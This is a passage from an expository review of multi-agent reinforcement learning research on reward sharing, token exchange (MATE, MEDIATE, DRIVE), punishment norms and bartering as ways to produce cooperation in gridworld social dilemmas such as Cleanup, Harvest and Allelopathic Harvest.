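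In a test that allowed free-riding, none of the three agents learned to clean. Each could decide at the start of an episode whether to join a common pool, whose members split their rewards equally. An agent that stayed out could eat what the others' cleaning produced and keep all of the reward. When a three-way split was imposed instead, the agents successfully divided the work. On the same map, no LIO agent specialised in cleaning.

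Imposed reward sharing can work even when it is partial. In Guo and colleagues' seven-agent version of the game, an exchange ratio of 0.5 produced the best returns, higher than those from a fully common reward. They suggest that an agent that keeps some of its own reward can more easily tell which of its actions earned it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures how much of its own reward an agent can keep in this kind of exchange before the dilemma returns.

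### Shares that follow a partner's influence

A fixed share pays the idle and the industrious alike. LASE, the method in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), recalculates the fraction at every step, separately for each partner. An agent estimates how much future reward it can expect given what partner j has just done. It compares this with what it would have expected on average, given its prediction of j's behavior. The fraction of its own reward that it gives to j is

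(estimate after j's actual action − average estimate) / [(N − 1) × (best estimate − worst estimate)],

where N is the number of agents and the best and worst estimates are taken over everything j could have done. If the result is negative, j gets nothing. The payments are zero-sum transfers.

In the planting example, the neighbour gets 3 if the planter plants and 0 if it doesn't. If the neighbour thought planting 40 percent likely, it expected 1.2, so it gives away (3 − 1.2)/3, or 60 percent, of its 3. The planter receives 1.8, which is more than its cost of 1. If the neighbour thought planting 90 percent likely, it gives away only 10 percent, or 0.3, and the planter loses by planting. Because the share depends on how far the reward exceeds the neighbour's expectation, a contributor receives less as it becomes more reliable. A planter that responded only to these payments would stop increasing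 its planting once it planted about two-thirds of the time.

The same thing limits cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma used to test LASE, where each agent gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.2 and a lone cooperator −0.2. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability q and predict each other correctly. Once the payments are included, cooperating earns an agent 1 − 1.2q more than defecting, whichever action the other takes, so the advantage disappears when q reaches 83 percent. The trained agents settled at a somewhat higher cooperation rate of about 93 percent, whereas ordinary learners defected.

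Replacing the prediction of a partner's action with the assumption that every action was equally likely made agents give away more in all four gridworlds tested. Collective returns were only slightly worse.

In the four-agent Cleanup run that the researchers examined closely, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples. It received the largest gifts from the other three, which narrowed the gap in rewards but did not close it. Equality was 0.80 for LASE and 0.50 for agents trained to maximize the group's total reward. Selfish learners scored 0.82, but only because they all earned about equally little. With eight agents on a larger map, the total reward was 56.5 for LASE, 1.3 for LIO and 0.1 for selfish learners.

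The paper calls giving "an autonomous decision", which is true in the sense that no central program sets the fractions. But an agent does not learn which fraction serves it best. It learns its moves by training on its reward after gifts, while the formula sets the fraction. An agent that would earn more by giving nothing cannot choose to do so, and a recipient cannot refuse a gift.

The formula does protect the giver from some partners. Among three scripted agents, a LASE agent gave the most to the one that always cleaned and the least to the one that always went for apples. When a single LASE agent played with three ordinary selfish learners, one of the three learned to clean. The other two ate apples alongside the LASE agent and gave the cleaner nothing.

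## How large the payments must be

Researchers usually choose the size of a payment themselves, such as a gift of 1 or half of another agent's reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) instead calculated the least that agents have to share. Their measure, the self-interest level, is the largest fraction of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation is still its best choice, whatever the others do.

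### The self-interest level of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Before play, all agents commit to reward exchange, the mutual share that Guo and colleagues also tested. If each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward, an agent ends up with

s × (its own reward) + (1 − s) / (n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 3, just as planting does. An agent that cooperates bears only the fraction s of this cost and receives 1 − s of the other agent's gain. Cooperating therefore changes its reward by

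3(1 − s) − s = 3 − 4s.

This is positive when s is below 3/4, so the self-interest level is 3/4. With the usual payoffs, where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2, the level is 2/3.

A planter with a one-sided share needs more than a third of its neighbour's reward. Under a mutual share, more than a quarter is enough, because the neighbour also takes on the same fraction of the planter's loss.

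Agents in larger groups have to share more of their rewards. Each agent's shared reward is split among more recipients, so a cooperator gets back less of the benefit it creates. If that benefit is 3 and goes in equal parts to all the other agents, the self-interest level is 3/(n + 2), which is 0.6 for three agents and 0.33 for seven.

Agents can give away less of their reward if they know who helps them. Willis and colleagues describe three agents in a circle, where each agent's cooperation benefits only the next. With equal sharing, each agent can again keep 0.6 of its reward. If each instead gives a quarter of its reward to the agent that helps it and nothing to the other, all three can keep 0.75.

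The self-interest level stays the same if every payoff doubles or rises by the same amount. A payment set as a share of rewards grows with them, whereas a fixed payment of 1 may be large in one game and negligible in another.

### Estimates for three gridworlds

A gridworld has no payoff table that shows what an agent gains or loses by cooperating. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* therefore estimates the self-interest level by training agents in three games from Melting Pot, a suite of test worlds for groups of learning agents.

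Two of the games are seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup. The third, Externality Mushrooms, has five agents. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 split among all agents, and a blue one gives 3 split among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

The researchers started training with one agent and added the others one at a time, while every agent kept all of its own reward. They then introduced sharing and lowered s in stages, training for 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps at each stage. They repeated the process with five random seeds.

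The experiments began with selfish groups because, if even these groups switched to cooperation at some value of s, cooperation was probably the only outcome learning could settle on. The estimate is the largest s at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any stage.

| Game | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 |
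| Externality Mushrooms | None, because it is not a social dilemma |

In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the map. The total for seven agents rose from 295 when each kept a share s = 0.33 of what it earned to 540 at s = 0.29. At 0.29, each agent gave away about 71 percent of its earnings but remained fairly selfish, because an apple it ate itself was still worth 2.5 times as much to it as one eaten by another agent.

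Results in Clean Up improved more gradually. In a recording made before sharing began, three agents cleaned at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared and returned only once apples had stopped growing. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time. It ate no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the others earned by eating them.

Sharing slightly reduced the total reward in Externality Mushrooms. A selfish agent already does best there by eating green mushrooms, because eating them makes more grow and the other agents eat those too.

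### Why these are only estimates

The mushroom game also shows a weakness of the method. When agents started in the full group of five instead of learning in smaller groups first, they ate almost only red mushrooms and did badly, though each would have gained by switching to green. They had failed to find their best strategy, but the result looked like a social dilemma.

The same failure could distort the other two estimates. Agents that overharvested at s = 0.33 may have had a selfish reason to do so, or they may not have learned that restraint would now earn them more. Agents that cooperated at 0.29 may have overlooked a profitable way to cheat.

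The agents' earlier training also matters. When the experiment began with agents that had each learned alone instead of a selfish group, they also came to cooperate at a value of s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. The estimates therefore describe how much sharing it takes to make an already selfish group cooperate, and a group that starts fresh may need less.

The standard for full cooperation itself comes from the results of learning agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents together never collected as much as one agent had collected alone, so their best total was well short of what the map could yield. The range for Clean Up also depends on a statistical cutoff. The researchers counted a result as worse than the best if its p-value was below 0.1, and the result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the range would have been 0.29 to 0.33,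 the same as for Commons Harvest.

Under mutual sharing, every agent gives up part of its own reward. These experiments show how much sharing is enough for cooperation, but not whether selfish agents would agree to share, because no agent could withdraw.

### MATE and its fixed tokens

An agent that pays for particular events must specify the payment as an amount rather than a percentage. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), which Phan and colleagues introduced in 2022 and tested further in 2024, every payment is a token of the same value x, normally 1.

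After each step, an agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected:

(reward now) + γ × (expected future reward from here) − (future reward it expected one step ago).

If the result is zero or more, the agent sends a token to each neighbour, meaning each agent within its communication range. A neighbour then does the same calculation for itself, with x added to its own reward. It replies with +x if its result is zero or more, and with −x otherwise. Each agent learns from

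(its reward from the game) + (the largest token it received) + (the lowest reply it received).

Because only the lowest reply counts, one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to fine the sender.

The tokens are added reward. An agent gives up no reward to send one, and if the neighbour accepts it, both agents gain x. If the neighbour rejects it, the sender loses x while the neighbour keeps the token, so a rejection between two agents amounts to a zero-sum transfer. The agents follow these rules automatically and do not learn whether to send tokens.

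Altmann and colleagues worked out how MATE changes the Prisoner's Dilemma. They assume that cooperators accept each other's tokens, that a cooperator rejects a defector's token and that two defectors send none. With the usual payoffs and a token of 1, the game becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| Agent defects | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better against a cooperator and equally good against a defector. With a smaller token, defecting against a defector would again be better. In general, the token must be at least as large as what an agent loses by cooperating with a defector, and at least a third of what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator.

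The assumptions may not hold, because agents compare each outcome with their expectations. An agent that expects exploitation is no longer disappointed by it and may accept the exploiter's token.

### MATE against gifts and LIO

Phan and colleagues tested MATE in the same versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin and Harvest that they used to test gifts. They counted only rewards from the game, so tokens could not inflate the totals.

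In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE and LIO agents learned to cooperate, unlike agents with gifts. In Coin with two and four agents, MATE agents had the highest total reward and most often left coins to the agent of the matching colour. LIO came second. With two agents, one LIO agent appears to have taken most of the coins and paid the other to stay away.

The methods differed little in Harvest with six agents. With twelve agents, the harvests of LIO groups and groups with gifts eventually declined, while MATE groups maintained theirs until training ended after 50,000 episodes.

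These results depend on how agents judge their situation. In a simpler version, agents compared their latest reward with their average so far and ignored the future. They ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and had the lowest total reward of any learning method in the twelve-agent Harvest.

The size of the payments may also have affected the comparison. A LIO agent could pay another agent at most 0.25 per step in Harvest, a quarter of a normal MATE token. When Phan and colleagues reduced the token to 0.25, MATE did worse than LIO in Harvest.

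### Rule-breakers and lost messages

Phan and colleagues also made one agent break the rules. In one test, it took no part in the exchange. In another, it answered other agents' tokens but sent none, so the others could not fine it. In a third, it sent tokens but ignored the replies when learning.

Each kind of rule-breaking reduced the total in four-agent Coin, and complete refusal reduced it most, but the groups still did better than independent learners. In twelve-agent Harvest, a single rule-breaker made no noticeable difference. Phan and colleagues attribute this to local communication, since a Harvest agent exchanges tokens only with agents it can see. A single rule-breaker is also a much smaller share of twelve agents than of four.

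Phan and colleagues report results for the group but not for the rule-breaker, so they do not show whether a selfish agent would gain by breaking the rules. The rule-breaker was also forced to break them. Cooperation might look less robust if every agent could learn to ignore its fines.

MATE was fairly robust to unreliable communication. In twelve-agent Harvest, its results remained good when each message had a 40 percent chance of failing, but fell sharply at 80 percent. It was more sensitive in Coin, where results worsened starting at a failure rate of 10 percent. Even at 80 percent, MATE agents in Coin did better than independent learners, while the LIO agents' total reward fell below that of agents acting at random.

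### Too small, too large or unequal

The value of the token mattered more than a few lost messages. In four-agent Coin, Phan and colleagues tried token values of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Only a value of 1 worked well. With any of the others, the agents earned less than they would have by moving at random. Smaller tokens left them too greedy. With larger ones, a single agent often "bribed" the rest to move away so that it could collect every coin.

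Harvest allowed a wider range of token values, and those from 0.5 to 2 all worked. With a token worth 4, most agents stopped eating apples because they earned more by standing near each other and exchanging tokens. Only agents with nobody in view kept eating.

In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) tested more token values in Coin with two, four and six agents. As the group grew, the range of values that worked narrowed, and 1.5 did better than 1. A value of 1 also failed in a two-agent version with smaller rewards.

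In another experiment, the two agents could have tokens of different values. Pairs cooperated most when both tokens were worth 1 or both were worth 2, and less when one was worth 1 and the other 2. The agent with the larger token influenced its partner more than its partner influenced it.

### How MEDIATE sets the token

MEDIATE keeps MATE's exchange but lets agents adjust the token and agree on a common value. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1. After every ten episodes, it changes the token by

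0.1 × (relative change in its estimate of future reward) × (size of the lowest reward it has ever received).

If the estimate rises from 10 to 12 and the lowest reward so far is −2, the token grows by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04. The token cannot become negative. It grows even when a negative estimate gets worse, because a fall from −10 to −12 is also a relative change of 0.2.

The agents use a technique called secret sharing to agree on a token value without revealing their own. Each agent splits its value into parts, keeps one and sends the rest to its neighbours. The agents then pass on only the sums of the parts they hold, and everyone can calculate the average token value from these sums.

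One version of MEDIATE starts each adjustment from the agreed average, and another starts from the agent's own previous value. The table shows the fraction of coins that went to an agent of the matching colour and the total reward in Harvest, averaged over eight runs.

| | Two-agent Coin, smaller rewards | Six-agent Coin | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, adjusting from the average | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1,212 |
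| MEDIATE, adjusting from its own value | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1,232 |
| Automatic tokens without agreement | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1,204 |
| MATE with a token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1,192 |
| Zero-sum gifts | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,230 |
| Independent learners | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |

Automatic adjustment helped most where the rewards had shrunk. In the six-agent game, agreement mattered more, and without it the agents did little better than the one in six expected by chance. In Harvest, no payment scheme clearly improved on independent learners, so that game provides little evidence about which token is best.

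Tokens that agents adjust automatically can be too small. In a later test, reported in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, MATE agents cooperated with each other in more than 87 percent of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 73 to 83 percent for agents that adjusted their tokens. The adjusted tokens settled at about 0.7, which is below the minimum of 1 for the usual payoffs, so an agent facing a defector would still do better to defect.

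*Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) lets the token vary from step to step. When an agent earns a reward and the group's situation has improved since the previous step, it sends a token equal to the improvement. If the situation has got worse, the agent deducts twice the decline from its own reward. In four-agent Coin, the total reward was 50 percent higher than under MATE with a token of 1, and slightly higher than with a token of 1.5.

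However, the agents did not learn to cooperate with variable tokens alone. They also needed the deduction, a built-in penalty for doing well while others did worse, which a purely selfish agent would have no reason to impose on itself.

### DRIVE and payments that follow the rewards

In 2026, Altmann and colleagues introduced Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), which replaces the token with the difference between two agents' rewards. When an agent's situation passes the same test as in MATE, the agent sends its latest reward to its neighbours. A neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

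If an agent has just earned 5 and its neighbour averages 2, the difference is −3, so the agent keeps 2 and its neighbour gains 3. Between two agents, the payment is a zero-sum transfer from the better-off agent to the other.

In larger groups, the gains and losses from an exchange need not cancel, because each agent counts only the lowest result. Suppose one agent earns 1, and two neighbours earn nothing and have averaged 0. The first agent loses 1 and each neighbour gains 1, so the exchange adds 1 unit of reward overall.

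In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. With the usual payoffs, the defector earns 0 and the cooperator averages −3. The difference of −3 moves from one to the other, so they swap payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| Agent defects | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. The table is the same as the one for a contract that makes a defector pay a cooperator 3, but the agents did not have to choose that number. If every payoff were ten times as large, the payment would be 30, and cooperating would still be better. A MATE token would have to increase from 1 to 10 to have the same effect.

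The full swap requires sustained exploitation. If two agents have been cooperating and one defects for the first time, the victim's average is still about −1. The defector then pays about 1 and ends up with −1, almost exactly what it would have received by cooperating. The penalty grows only as the victim's average falls. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that one unlucky step would not trigger a large payment.

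### When the rewards change

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with older methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin with two and with four agents, and Harvest with twelve agents. With fixed rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well. DRIVE agents cooperated slightly more in four-agent Coin, and MATE agents cooperated slightly more in Harvest.

The researchers then multiplied every reward by a number that changed over 4,000 rounds of training, with ten episodes in each round.

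| Type of change | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Steady growth | Rises from 1 to 5 |
| Decay | Falls from 1 to about 0.02 |
| Steps | Starts at 10 and rises by 1 every 1,000 rounds |
| Waves | Swings between 0 and a peak that shrinks over time |

Growth, decay and steps in the multiplier barely affected DRIVE. With waves, cooperation dipped whenever the multiplier neared zero and there was almost nothing to gain or lose, but it quickly recovered.

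MATE maintained cooperation only when rewards grew steadily in Harvest. In every other case, its agents cooperated much less than before, and sometimes less than independent learners. Under decay, this happened because a coin was worth about 0.02 by the end while a token was still worth 1, so the agents had far more to gain from tokens than from the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with growing rewards, a token of 1 became too small almost as soon as training began.

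LIO agents kept cooperating in four-agent Coin under all four changes but cooperated less in the other games, especially under the waves. LIO can learn new payments, but this takes time, and the payments can't exceed its cap. Altmann and colleagues also tested inequity aversion, in which agents dislike earning more or less than others. In Coin, it never did better than independent learning.

All these changes applied equally to every agent, so they changed the unit of reward but not the dilemma. Altmann and colleagues give worn sensors as an example of why rewards might change, but a worn sensor would usually affect only one agent. DRIVE could then treat a faulty reading as exploitation and trigger a payment.

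DRIVE also compares agents' earnings rather than their contributions, so an idle agent, whose average reward is low, can collect payments from agents that work. This may do little harm in Coin and Harvest, where cooperating mostly means holding back. The experiments with MATE, MEDIATE and DRIVE did not include Cleanup, where some agents must work so that others can eat.

### Staying out of the exchange

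Nothing enforces DRIVE's payments. A defector is fined only after it reports its reward, and Altmann and colleagues calculate that one that doesn't report keeps its full payoff of 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that it loses the benefits of taking part, but these are small, because two cooperating agents have equal rewards and pay each other nothing. A selfish agent that could choose would therefore defect without reporting its reward and get 0 instead of −1.

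Agents also have a reason to lie, because a neighbour that understates its average receives a larger payment. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false answers could undermine cooperation. They calculate that a defector that reports its reward will still pay if it has at least one honest neighbour, but they did not test rule-breaking in training.

MATE gives agents a better reason to take part. With the usual payoffs and a token of 1, a silent defector gets 0 against a cooperator, while two cooperators that exchange tokens get 1 each. The difference comes entirely from the reward that the tokens add. If the tokens were money, someone outside the group would have to pay each agent 2 in every round of mutual cooperation, although their cooperation raises each agent's reward from the game by only 1.

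## Paying for planting, and for sharing that nobody sees

In Cleanup, apples soon fill the field once agents clear enough waste, and an apple is worth the same to every agent. Planting takes longer to produce rewards, and agents may disagree about what to plant. Allelopathic Harvest, the main gridworld where agents contribute by planting, has both problems.

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied the game with 24 agents and 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent plants by firing a beam at an unripe plant, which changes the plant's colour. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so the group eats most if it turns the whole map one colour. Each agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Planting earns no reward and takes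 time away from eating.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a smaller version, with 16 agents and 384 plants that can be red, green or blue. Eight agents prefer red and eight prefer green. An agent takes on the colour it plants and may turn grey again when it eats, so the others can usually recognise a free rider.

### What one planting is worth

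In the 16-agent version, each site grows a berry with probability 0.0000025 × c per step, where c is the number of plants of that colour. The c plants together therefore produce up to 0.0000025 × c² berries per step, but somewhat fewer in practice because a site that already holds a berry can't grow another.

Suppose that 150 plants are red, 80 are green and the other 154 are blue. If an agent turns one green plant red, the number of berries per step rises by

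0.0000025 × [(151² − 150²) − (80² − 79²)] = 0.0000025 × (301 − 159) ≈ 0.00036.

That is 0.36 extra berries over 1,000 steps, or about 0.02 for each of the 16 agents. The growth constant is twice as large in the versions described by Leibo and colleagues and in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which would double both figures.

The planter also gives up little. The whole map grows at most 0.13 berries per step in this state, or 0.008 per agent. If planting takes three steps, including the time to get into position, the planter loses about 0.025 berries. Its own share of the benefit over 1,000 steps is almost as large. But Vinitsky and colleagues' agents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which shrinks the planter's share to about 0.002. The benefit to the whole group, discounted the same way, is 0.036. This is slightly more than the planter loses, so a payment could leave the agents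 a little better off overall.

However, they would not all gain. The table shows how the same planting changes an agent's reward over 1,000 steps if everyone eats an equal share of each colour.

| | Agent prefers red | Agent prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| More red berries | +0.094 | +0.047 |
| Fewer green berries | −0.025 | −0.050 |
| Total | +0.069 | −0.003 |

Half of the agents lose slightly from the planting, even before paying for it. If a contract needed everyone's consent, this half would veto it unless the agents that prefer red compensated them.

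The value of a planting also depends on how many plants already share its colour. When the plants are evenly split, with 128 of each colour, changing the first one adds only 0.005 berries over 1,000 steps, about a seventieth as much as in the example. Yet turning every plant the same colour would triple growth, from 0.12 to 0.37 berries per step. An agent that paid for each planting according to its immediate effect would offer almost nothing for the early ones, even though the later ones depend on them.

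Learning what to pay would be harder still. At the growth rates in the example, an agent eats about eight berries in 1,000 steps, and that number typically varies by about three through chance alone. One planting changes it by 0.02. Training an incentive function like LIO's would therefore take a very large number of plantings.

### What agents learned with punishment

Köster and colleagues separated the difficulty of starting to plant together from the temptation to free-ride later. When every plant was yellow at the start, agents learned to leave the plants as they were, even if they preferred other colours. When the five colours started out equally common and all agents had the same taste, they planted until about 58 percent of the plants were the same colour and then stopped. Everyone would have gained from more planting, but each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to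 others. Four equal groups with different tastes did worst, because they kept replacing each other's plants.

A larger group could sometimes get smaller groups to plant its preferred color. In a longer run, 11 agents preferred red, and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups that each preferred another color. Two of the smaller groups eventually learned to plant red.

These agents could also remove each other from play for 200 steps with a zapping beam, and they coordinated better when Köster and colleagues disabled it. An agent can use the beam to punish another for not planting or for planting the wrong colour, but it can also use it to drive a competitor away from ripe berries, which an independent learner has a more direct reason to do.

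Vinitsky and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for punishing the behaviour that the rest of the group punishes. In their game, the first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. If it is hit again while marked, it loses 10 reward and is removed for another 25 steps. All agents have access to a record of every chance one had to hit another and whether it did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view. An agent receives an extra 0.2 reward for hitting an agent that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and loses 0.4 for hitting any other agent.

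Over 20 runs, these agents turned more than half of the plants one colour on average. Their collective return was higher than that of ordinary learners with the same beam, even after Vinitsky and colleagues deducted the penalties. The number of hits hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from how agents used the beam. Most groups settled early on a pattern of planting and largely kept it until training ended, although one went back to free-riding.

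Some groups settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue and punish free riders early in training, their classifiers learned to label blue planting as approved, and the group kept enforcing it.

The punished agent bears most of the loss, and no other agent receives what it loses. The punisher gives up only the time it takes to fire. But the designers added the punisher's extra 0.2 as an internal motive, so the experiment does not show that purely selfish agents would enforce planting.

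The classifier also had to stop learning partway through training. When Vinitsky and colleagues tested the same method in a cleaning game, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then declined. One possible reason is that a classifier becomes worse at identifying free-riding once free riders become rare, much as the LIO harvester began paying for misses after its partner stopped missing.

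Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) later found similar weaknesses in other worlds. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, they report that ordinary learners that could punish often failed to cooperate in four gridworlds. They also tested a norm-based method that, like the one from Vinitsky and colleagues, gives agents extra reward for punishing in line with the group. With this method, both agents in the Coin game ended up punishing everything and collecting no coins because they were pursuing the extra reward.

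Tang and colleagues' own method produced cooperation in all four worlds, none of which involved planting. With this method, a punisher loses as much as its target, and punishes less often if the target's behaviour doesn't improve. Agents again don't decide for themselves whether punishing is worthwhile, because a formula sets how likely they are to punish and how severely.

### Payment for planting remains untested

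Agents could also enforce a norm by rewarding those who follow it. Vinitsky and colleagues mention this possibility but do not study it. No published experiment appears to have agents pay each other for planting, in Allelopathic Harvest or elsewhere. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) describes another world with seeds, plants and seasons, but its agents earn reward only from the plants they harvest, minus a fixed penalty for harvesting.

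The evidence from Cleanup, where enforced contracts kept agents cleaning, is therefore only suggestive. But it gives some reason for optimism, because the environment can detect a colour change as easily as cleared waste. A contract could set a price for each plant an agent turns red, without any agent having to work out how many berries will follow.

But a price per plant would be easier to exploit than a price per piece of waste. Agents in Cleanup cannot make new waste to be paid for clearing it, but in Allelopathic Harvest one agent could turn a red plant green so that another could be paid for turning it red again. Even without payments, agents in an earlier version of Vinitsky and colleagues' game learned to keep recolouring plants just to avoid the grey colour that marked them as free riders after eating. The researchers then changed the rule so that agents turn grey less often as one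 colour takes over.

A test would also need agents with different tastes. If all 16 preferred red, as in Leibo and colleagues' version, they would all gain from red planting and would find it much easier to agree on a contract.

### Bartering fruit

Trade in goods avoids most of these difficulties, because the benefit goes to one known partner and arrives soon. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied such trade in a gridworld called Fruit Market, where five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers share a map for 1,000 steps. At a ripe tree, an Apple Farmer has a 100 percent chance per step of harvesting apples but only a 5 percent chance of harvesting bananas. It gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For Banana Farmers, the harvest chances and rewards are reversed.

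Each farmer therefore holds fruit that its partner values more. A farmer that gives away one piece loses a meal worth 1, and its partner gains a meal worth 8. If both give one piece, each has a net gain of 7. This social dilemma has the same structure as the one between two neighbours who can plant for each other.

Johanson and colleagues prevent agents from taking fruit in a trade without giving any back. An agent can make any of 18 offers, such as one apple for two bananas, which nearby agents can see. When two agents within four squares of each other make compatible offers, the environment swaps the fruit in a single step. An agent can cancel its offer before a swap but cannot back out afterwards. Both agents trade fruit they already hold, so they need no credit or added reward.

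Agents quickly learned to harvest the fruit they were good at, trade it for the other kind and eat that. They were still trading when training ended, after an average of 800 million steps per agent. They settled on three apples for three bananas when both kinds of tree were equally common, but three apples for only two bananas when apple trees were twice as common.

By contrast, agents that could only drop fruit on the ground or hand it to the nearest agent rarely did either, and they soon stopped entirely. An agent that receives an apple can eat it and give nothing back, so the first giver usually just loses an apple. Agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma also stopped giving each other reward.

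Enforcement alone was not enough to start trade. Agents normally lose 1 per step after 30 steps without eating, which gives them a reason to carry spare fruit. Without this penalty, they harvested mostly the fruit they liked to eat and ate it at once, so they had almost nothing to trade. Trade also failed to develop when Johanson and colleagues used an older learning algorithm. Only half of those agents ever earned more than they would have by standing still and going hungry.

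The rules for matching offers affected how much agents traded and how they divided the gain. When the environment swapped fruit only between agents whose offers matched exactly, little or no trade developed in 4 of 14 settings. When agents could instead accept the best nearby offer with one action, they traded more and earned more in total. But in all 14 settings, one kind of farmer learned to make the offers while the other accepted them, and the price favoured those making the offers. When apple and banana trees were equally common, Banana Farmers earned almost 1,500 per episode and Apple Farmers just over 1,000. In theory, the agent that proposes a contract has a similar advantage.

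### A key left for someone else

Fruit Market makes every offer visible. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies the opposite case, where an agent can't tell that another has helped it. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. Whoever finds the key can open its own door and then drop the key for its partner. Agents see only the nine squares around them, so an agent that comes across the key doesn't know whether its partner has used it or never found it.

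In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards give an agent a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and give both agents another 1.0 once both doors are open. The "hidden gifts" are keys that one agent drops for the other to use, and no agent transfers reward to another. The task is not a social dilemma, because an agent that has already opened its door has no more use for the key. It loses almost nothing by dropping the key and may gain the largest reward in the game.

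Even so, agents trained with nine different algorithms opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Some learned to open their own doors but kept the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem. Dropping the key benefits an agent only later, and only if its partner has learned to find and use it. An agent that drops the key too early loses the reward for its own door.

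Letting agents observe their own last action helped. With the memory built into their networks, they could then connect the shared reward with having dropped the key. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they led to high rewards, now did much better than random, although their success varied widely. Agents trained with the other methods still failed. Adding a term to the learning rule, based on how an agent's own policy affects the shared reward, made success more consistent. To use this term, an agent must know which part of its reward is shared.

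### Why a beneficiary cannot pay for what it cannot see

The same game shows what a payment would require. A beneficiary can base its payment only on what it observes. If it pays p(o) after observing o, a contributor's expected gain in payments from contributing is

Σₒ p(o) × [P(o if it contributes) − P(o if it does not)].

If contributing doesn't change the probability of any of the beneficiary's observations, every difference in brackets is zero, so no payment rule can reward the contribution.

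With the key, the difference is not always zero. An agent could pay its partner whenever it finds the key, and a partner that had kept the key would get nothing. But a partner that had never touched the key would receive the same payment as one that had used it and left it behind, so the agent cannot pay specifically for sharing. In a larger group, it would not even know which agent to pay.

The reward of 1.0 for opening both doors already works like a payment for results. It is twice the reward for an agent's own door, and an agent that keeps the key can't get it. Most of the algorithms still failed to learn from it. A payment from the partner that arrived just as late would probably be no easier to learn from, unless the agent could remember what it had done to earn it.

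For planting, the differences in the formula are tiny. Suppose an agent judged planting only by its own meals and paid 1 for every berry it ate. A planting like the one in the example would then earn the planter about 0.02 more over 1,000 steps. Most of the money would go to an agent that would have received it anyway.

Vinitsky and colleagues avoid this problem by making planters change colour, so agents who weren't there can tell what they did. The key game has no such mark, but the environment could record who drops the key and enforce a contract that pays for dropping it. The contract would have to pay only when the partner then opens its door. Otherwise, an agent could collect repeatedly by picking up the key and dropping it again.

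## New partners, unequal agents and language models

Most experiments with payments measure cooperation among agents that trained together. The payer has had thousands of episodes to learn what its partners respond to, and they have had as long to adapt to its payments. Cooperation that depends on this shared history may break down when a partner changes. Many payment schemes also rely on agents that value the same things equally and can see each other's rewards.

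### Playing with strangers

Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot to test agents with partners they have never met. Researchers first train a group of agents in one of the suite's games. Members of the group then play test scenarios in which separately trained agents take some of the places. No agent learns during the test, and the score counts only the tested group's returns. The group's members are the majority in some scenarios, while in others they join an established group with its own conventions, such as cleaning in Cleanup only if others do. In another kind of scenario, copies of one trained agent fill every place.

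The suite draws players independently from the trained group, so agents cannot count on a fixed division of labour. For example, Dong and colleagues' team has three payers and two cleaners. If five players were drawn from it at random, with repeats allowed, fewer than two would be cleaners about a third of the time.

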